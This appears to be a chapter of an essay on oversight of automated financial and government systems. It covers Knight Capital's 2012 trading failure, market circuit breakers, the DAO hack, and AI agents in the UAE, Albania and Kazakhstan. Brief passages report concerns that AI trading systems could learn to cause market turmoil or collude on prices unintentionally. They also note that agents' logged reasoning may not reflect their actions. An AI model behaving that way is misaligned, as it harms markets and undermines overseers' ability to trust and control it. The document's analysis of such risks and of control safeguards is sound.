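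In July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and had no working counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) put the loss at $440 million, but the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

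Knight could have ended this at any moment by disconnecting the system. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Managers then saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew steadily, it passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

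The firm also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

An SEC rule written after the flash crash already required brokers to block erroneous orders and their chief executives to certify the controls every year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if this system failed. In 2011 a different system had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and Knight had fixed only that fault. A ministry could make the same mistake by checking that each safeguard exists without testing it against a failure.

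The NYSE cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, which affected six stocks, the Daily Maverick reported. Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of its mistaken trades but did not get it, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). To survive, it raised $400 million from investors in exchange for stock convertible into about 267 million shares, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced. At about $1.50 a share, the deal gave the investors most of the company. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty.

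Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a conference there was "no reason to put a firm at risk" over one big mistake. But cancelling all the trades would have taken money from people who had traded in good faith and given brokers less reason to test their software. Knight's owners bore the loss from its error, while Robodebt's victims had to fight for years to get their money back.

### Ways to stop and undo trades

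Markets now use several tools, each of which misses some errors:

| Tool | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading after a large price move | Errors that hardly move the price |
| Price band | Blocks trades outside a set range and lets others continue | Errors inside the range |
| Kill switch | Cuts off one firm's or one program's orders | Trades already made |
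| Trade cancellation | Undoes trades far from a reference price | Losses below the threshold |

A month after the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Schapiro later said that such measures had limited the damage from Knight, according to the law firm CMS (2012), but they could not have prevented all of it. Knight traded 154 stocks, and the SEC found price moves of more than 10% in 37 of those it traded most heavily. A kill switch linked to Knight's own limits would have worked regardless of price moves, and the European Union has required trading firms to have a kill switch since 2018.

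Pauses can also cause problems. Bloomberg Law describes how single mistaken trades halted trading in Intel and Cisco shares in 2010. American exchanges switched to price bands in 2013, but on 24 August 2015 the new system still triggered almost 1,300 halts, which made it hard to value funds that held the halted shares. A pause must also be long enough for whoever is meant to react. An advisory committee thought a five-second pause had been enough in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

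Cancelling a trade can cause a loss for the other party. Suppose a buyer pays $15 for the $40 share during a crash and resells it at $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the buyer has to buy another share at $40 and loses $2 instead of gaining $23. Buyers who fear this may stay out of the market just when sellers need them. In September 2010 the exchanges therefore fixed their thresholds in advance. In an event that affects 20 or more securities, they cancel trades priced at least 30% away from the reference price. Under that rule, the investor who sold at $17 would also have recovered the share.

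Brokers normally have to ask for a trade to be cancelled within 30 minutes. This limit gives everyone certainty, but it caused trouble in June 2010, when an error credited brokers with ten times too many shares in the bank US Bancorp. Traders bought and sold them for three days at about $80 instead of $800. The NYSE first announced that the trades would stand because of the deadline. Four days later it reinterpreted its rule and cancelled them.

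NYSE could change its mind because it had authority over the market and its records. Brokers accept an exchange's rules when they join. In 2010, shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade, so the exchange could often correct the record before anyone had paid.

### The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, had no such operator. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger of a currency called ether. The fund was a smart contract, a program on the ledger that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. Investors put in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, according to the SEC's 2017 report on the fund. They could vote on projects or withdraw their share into a separate fund.

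The withdrawal code paid people before reducing their balances. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. Someone with 100 ether who made 20 requests before the code updated the balance would receive 2,000 ether. On 17 June 2016 the attacker began moving out about 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description in ordinary language, so some people argued that the attacker had merely used the rules as written.

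Nobody could pause the fund, and the curators who vetted its projects had no control over withdrawals. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. The fund's code happened to lock the attacker's withdrawal for 27 days, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write new network software. The software would transfer the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money, but only if the people running the network's computers installed it.

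Most of them did, and the change took effect on 20 July. Investors who used the new ledger recovered their ether. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's withdrawal is still valid.

This reversal followed no existing rule, unlike an exchange's cancellation. An informal vote weighted by ether holdings favoured it, but the voters held only a small fraction of all ether. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets relied on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Despite the earlier precedent, the community never adopted a proposal to release it.

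Designers often leave out a central operator, because anyone who can reverse a theft can also seize a lawful payment. Other systems have one, such as the dollar-linked token USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens in a particular account. Users of such a system need to know who the operator is and what rules bind it. A state that paid benefits through a contract with no operator might be unable to carry out a court's order to correct a payment.

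### AI agents that trade and pay

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also considered whether trading systems might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without anyone intending this. The danger resembles the unplanned collusion in the pricing simulations, but it could affect the whole market.

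Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI would follow the crowd. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested language models in a classic trading experiment in which each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what others have done. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, but they could still be led to herd when the instructions guided them to maximise profit. The result eases concern about imitation more than concern about agents that all receive the same news and interpret it identically.

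Another 2025 study, by Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada, tested a general-purpose model from OpenAI on managing a bank's cash during the day. Without special training, it kept money in reserve for urgent payments and limited delays, much as a careful manager would. The scenarios were simple, and the model only made recommendations.

Caution could also become a problem if every bank's agent waited to be paid first. Suppose bank A owes $10 million to B, B owes the same to C, and C owes the same to A. No money would move, although a single $10 million payment would let all three settle. A central bank that sees all the payments can break this deadlock, which is another reason to have an operator.

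Responsibility is harder to assign when firms do not understand their systems. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so delegation to AI was still at an early stage. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the authorities of the largest economies, found that regulators still lacked much of the data they needed to monitor AI. The next month Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that would cover AI agents and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks.

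A British parliamentary committee went further in January 2026, criticising the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened. It called for stress tests of AI-driven market shocks and clearer guidance on which managers are responsible for harm caused by AI. Holding a licensed firm responsible worked at Knight, where the orders clearly came from one broker. It will be harder when a customer's own agent pays a false invoice, because the bank received a valid instruction and the customer never saw the invoice.

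### Stopping a system that people live on

A ministry that uses AI to decide on benefits needs a way to stop the AI's decisions without stopping the payments. When an exchange halts trading for five minutes, shareholders still own their shares and most can wait, but a family that relies on a benefit to pay the rent cannot wait for long.

The safest response to a suspected fault depends on whether the ministry is collecting money or paying it out. The ministry can pause new debts, penalties and benefit cuts with little harm to the people concerned, while continuing to pay each household the last amount it had verified. Rosa, whose payment the AI wrongly cut from $600 to $430, would keep receiving $600.

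Continuing the old payments would give some households too much. Suppose the ministry pays a million households an average of $600 a month, and 20,000 of them should have had their payments cut by $170. Continuing for a month would overpay those households by $3.4 million in total, whereas stopping all payments would withhold $600 million. New applicants have no earlier payment to continue, so the ministry would also need emergency grants and staff who could approve them.

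Pausing a carbon levy is easier, because a firm can keep the disputed money until someone checks the meter. But if the levy pays for household benefits, the treasury has to cover the shortfall.

Undoing past payments is also harder than cancelling trades, because an exchange can often act before the money moves, while a household may have spent a mistaken payment on food weeks before anyone discovers the error. A 30-minute deadline for complaints suits brokers who watch their screens all day, but it would not work for someone like Deanna Amato, the café employee in the Robodebt case, who learned of her debt only months after the department issued it.

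## Governments that are putting AI agents to work on public money

No ministry has yet handed its benefit decisions to an AI as Rosa's did. The closest real cases are the United Arab Emirates, which is putting AI agents into tax and purchasing offices; Albania, which has an AI "minister" for public procurement; and Kazakhstan, whose state wealth fund gave an AI a vote on its board. In all three countries, the software has so far done less than was announced, and in Albania and Kazakhstan the announced roles also appear to exceed what the law allows.

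### The UAE's target

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. He said AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. In May the federal Cabinet approved a framework for the programme and a plan to train 80,000 employees.

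The first four agents, launched on 20 May, have more modest jobs. According to The National, the procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services, the customer service agent finds information for staff, and the technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems. The tax agent should improve how the government verifies and reviews data, so that audits go faster and more firms comply. These descriptions don't give any agent the power to assess a tax or issue a penalty.

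A small change in procedure could give the tax agent that power. Suppose it compares a shop's reported sales with its bank records and finds a difference of 50,000 dirhams. The agent has only given advice if an auditor then asks the shop to explain, but if the difference becomes a tax bill unless the shop disproves it, the government has delegated the assessment, which is the change Robodebt made.

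Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the UAE company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the government could reach its 50% target if it counted services that AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought concerns about trust and accountability would still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

### What the agents do so far

Most of the agents known to complete transactions belong to individual emirates rather than the federal government. WAM (2026), the state news agency, reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In July, Ajman announced the country's first trade licence renewal by an AI agent. Dubai's transport authority has developed an assistant that can pay a driver's fines before renewing the vehicle's registration. These agents are at Korinek's third level, acting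 within limits, because people have already set the fees and the customer wants the transaction.

The published results come from the agencies themselves. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services (76%) autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on the same framework for matching payments, which accounts for 62 of those 76 percentage points. The count also doesn't show how many decisions were right. To measure that, an outside auditor would have to check a random sample of cases, including refusals, and compare the error rate with that of officials. Nobody appears to have published such a check of the federal AI agents.

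### The control tower and the "red line"

In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described the federal government's main safeguard, an "agent control tower". Every federal agent must connect to the tower, which logs each action along with the agent's reasoning, according to Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored as UAE moves to automate*. People and other AI systems continuously audit the agents to make sure none exceeds its authority.

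A complete log would help an investigator reconstruct a mistake, but the recorded reasoning may be less reliable than the recorded actions, as it was with Anto and Vazquez's pricing agents. A log also would not prevent a mistake by itself, just as Knight Capital's warning emails did not. The tower would need limits that block an action automatically and an official with authority to halt an agent. Al Olama mentioned monitoring and auditing, but did not say who could order a halt or how quickly.

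He did compare the agents' permissions to the "maker and checker" rule in banks, where one person prepares a payment and another approves it. Applied to tax penalties, this rule could catch an error before any money moved. But reviewers at the office with 10,000 notices a day would still have no time to read them.

Al Olama said the government had mapped its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. He said it was not considering the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high. The 50% target would therefore cover about five-sevenths of the services the government thinks suitable. He called decisions that affect a person's livelihood "a red line" for AI.

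That line is difficult to draw between services. Al Olama gave some document renewals as an example of lower-risk work, but a shop owner whose trade licence is not renewed may have to close. Refusing a renewal is therefore a high-risk decision, although granting one through the same service is low-risk. The government could let agents grant renewals and send every refusal to an official. It could similarly let an agent close a tax audit in the taxpayer's favour but not issue a bill.

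### The critics' case

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former digital minister of Slovenia, called the UAE's plan "reckless" soon after the April announcement. They argue that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake usually harms one. They add that a chain of automated steps makes the cause of an error hard to trace, and that people end up having to prove their innocence.

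Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They attribute the Dutch childcare scandal to the design of a self-learning system, although the repayment rule caused much of the harm. They also say that agents will make the old failures worse, but no record of the UAE's agents yet supports or refutes this. Their argument about appeals is stronger. They imagine a single mother whose childcare benefit stops after an agent flags her bank activity, and whose appeal passes from one automated system to another while her rent comes due.

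The government answers, in part, that its red line would keep an agent from making that decision. Al Olama also said the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. In a guide issued in August, a national committee told designers to explain each step, get the customer's consent before an agent acts, and report what the agent has done. Since October, a federal laboratory has let ministries test new services with users before launch.

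These rules suit services that people ask for, such as renewing a vehicle registration, because the driver can consent. No firm will consent to a tax penalty, so an agent with coercive powers would need other safeguards, such as advance notice, a statement of reasons and a person who hears objections. Taxpayers in the UAE can already ask the Federal Tax Authority to reconsider a decision, and can then go to a disputes committee and the courts. If an agent had influenced the decision, the committee would need access to the control tower's log.

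The critics also object that the government judges ministries by how fast they adopt AI and how well they master it. Al Olama says it measures success by people's quality of life. Both may be true, but adoption is much easier to measure than quality of life, and a minister with a two-year deadline has a reason to automate a doubtful service now and learn about the effects later. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect other governments to feel pressure to follow. An analyst quoted by Computer Weekly, who is far more favourable to the plan, expects the same of the UAE's Gulf neighbours.

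### How a chatbot became a "minister"

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as minister of state for AI, with the job of overseeing public procurement, according to the EU's Institute for Security Studies, EUISS (2025). The national IT agency, AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and it began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding them would move from ministries to the AI "step-by-step".

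The law gave Diella none of this power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the president's decree did not include Diella among the 16 Cabinet members it listed, and made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW adds that under Albania's constitution only a natural person can be a Cabinet member.

Rama is therefore answerable for setting up and running Diella, but it is less clear who would answer for a particular decision it makes. The government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), which carries a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. The lack of a responsible person has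 had little effect so far because Diella awards no contracts, but it would matter as soon as a company lost a contract because of Diella's assessment.

North Macedonia's digital transformation minister, Stefan Andonovski, objects to the very idea. Telegrafi's *Andonovski* reports that he called the neighbouring country's appointment a mistake because citizens vote for people with judgement and a political profile. His objection, like Erman and Furendal's argument about who sets a society's goals, applies more to the title than to the software, since a tool that checks bids against published criteria would not set any goals.

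In practice Diella has remained an assistant. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a *New York Times* article from January 2026, reports that Diella helps people apply for public services online, where they no longer have to bribe an official to get a document quickly. That benefit comes from putting services online and does not show that an AI can judge a tender fairly.

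### What Albania's procurement system does

El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* also quotes Rama as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. When he presented a new procurement model in November 2026, the government announced that technology would support every stage while people made the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a release from its media agency, MIA. In 24 ore's *Rama*, however, he calls a procurement process carried out entirely by AI a dream that the government is still working towards.

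The system of November 2026 is mainly a reorganisation of people. A specialised central purchasing body now plans and runs the tenders that ministries used to run themselves. The AI part does not exist yet, but Rama said at the presentation that the government was ready to start building it. He wants it to analyse risks, prepare tender documents and draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on every business, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates. Diella would also supervise how officials set budget ceilings and evaluate bids. A second AI, Gjoni, would work on a range of procurement tasks, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

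Reports conflict on when AI will start being used in tenders. According to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), published on 7 October, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj promised a start "within autumn". The government's own account, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives her target as autumn of the following year, meaning 2027.

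The later date is much more credible. Rama had already set 2027 as the deadline in March, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In May, he said that the World Bank had just cleared 450 pages of technical specifications and that construction could begin, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. Six months later, he was still announcing that construction was about to start. Between those two statements, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development", according to ABC Color.

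Once the system runs, an AI that only recommends could still determine who wins. Suppose a tender gives 60% of the marks for price and 40% for quality, and the cheapest bid gets full marks for price:

| | Price | Price score | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €10.0 million | 100 | 70 | 88.0 |
| Firm B | €10.5 million | 95.2 | 78 | 88.3 |

Firm B wins, but if the AI had scored Firm B's quality at 77 instead of 78, its total would have been 87.9 and Firm A would have won. Legally, the official who signs the result makes the decision, but a single point in the AI's score determined who receives a €10 million contract.

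Rama says that anyone with concerns will be able to follow and manually check the process. This safeguard would be strong if Firm A could see both bids and the reasons for the 78, but weak if it could see only that the marks add up. Firms would also need a quick way to correct their virtual files. If a register wrongly showed that a firm had an unpaid tax bill, the error could exclude it from every tender at once, and a firm that no longer collects its own certificates might not notice until it had lost a contract.

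### The corruption case at Diella's agency

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into rigged procurement at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, Tirana Times reports. They accuse senior officials of steering tenders to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project investigation. The prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August 2026, and no court has ruled on the accusations. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform for wrongdoing.

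The case weakens Rama's argument that technology has no friends and accepts no favours, because the people who write its specifications, choose its data and hold its passwords may have friends and accept favours. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that someone could alter the code or the training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace. An outside body could make this harder by keeping its own copy of every bid, score and version of the software, and rerunning old tenders to see whether the results changed. AKSHI should not be that body, whatever the courts decide about its managers.

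Prosecutors also suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A right of appeal protects little if bidders are afraid to use it. Random audits would help because they do not depend on a complaint.

### A vote on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund

Other governments have given AI systems official-sounding roles. Romania introduced an "AI councilor" called Ion in 2023 to summarise citizens' wishes, but Kayser-Bril notes that its public demonstration was staged and that its website had stopped working by early 2025. Ion had no decision-making power. Kazakhstan went further by giving an AI a formal vote over public assets.

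Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, managed about $88 billion in assets at the end of 2025, including oil and gas companies, uranium mines and railways, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. In October 2025 the fund added an AI called SKAI to its board as an independent voting member. By early January it had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items, a manager at the fund said in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). SKAI gave an opinion on every item and then voted, and it supported almost all of them, as the other directors did.

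SKAI therefore voted on between 18 and 42 items, and its vote probably changed few results, if any. Its opinions may have influenced the other directors, but it is impossible to tell from unanimous votes. The board could find out by having the human directors record a provisional vote before reading SKAI's opinion. A director that nearly always agrees is also a weak check on management.

The fund's appointment of SKAI appears to conflict with Kazakh law. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026 that the country's financial regulator had told an association of minority shareholders in a letter that only a natural person may sit on a company's board, even at a state-owned company. The regulator added that an independent director must exercise professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. The letter is not a court ruling,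 but opponents of a board decision could use it to challenge a close vote. If a board of nine approved an investment by five votes to four with SKAI in the majority, an opponent could argue that SKAI's vote was invalid and the result was a tie.

The fund's chief executive said in January that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. His statement that AI would "take part" is as vague as the UAE's 50% figure, since it could be either a forecast or a binding order.

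In November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained the same chief executive on suspicion of corruption. Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) reports that the government appointed a successor on 1 December. The suspicion is unproven and does not concern SKAI. But one stated purpose of SKAI's appointment was to make the fund more transparent, and an AI that runs on closed servers can examine only the information it receives. If managers left something out of the board papers, SKAI could not question employees or visit a site.

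### Comparing the grants of authority

The table rates each case on the four levels of delegation Korinek describes, and on whether someone is accountable for mistakes, whether people can appeal, and whether officials can switch the system off.

| | Degree of delegation | Responsible person | Route of appeal | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence renewals in the emirates | Level 3: acts within limits | Partial: an institution, with no named official | Partial: customers can track requests, but review by a person is not guaranteed | Easy while staff can still process renewals |
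| UAE tax audit agent | Level 1 or 2: checks data for officials | Partial: the tax authority as an institution | Clear: the existing tax appeals | Easy while auditors can work without it |
| Diella in procurement | None yet; level 2 planned | Partial: Rama for running it, nobody for individual decisions | Clear for now: the ordinary procurement appeals | Easy, because people run the tenders |
| SKAI | Level 2, plus one formal vote of doubtful validity | Missing for its own vote | Partial: challenges to the board's decisions in court | Easy: the state, as sole shareholder, can remove it |

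Responsibility is the weakest area. An institution can pay compensation, but a wrongly audited firm also needs to know which official can correct its file today. The National reports that more than 400 UAE officials are responsible for the AI strategy, but that does not identify who can correct a firm's file. A ministry could fix this by publishing the name of one official responsible for each agent it runs.

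All four systems are easy to switch off mainly because they do so little. Switching them off could become harder in Albania once businesses stop keeping certificates and officials stop checking them, and in the UAE once renewals arrive faster than the remaining staff can process them. A government could test its dependence by turning each agent off for a few days every year and measuring how long people wait. If staff could not manage, the government would find out while it could still turn the agent back on.
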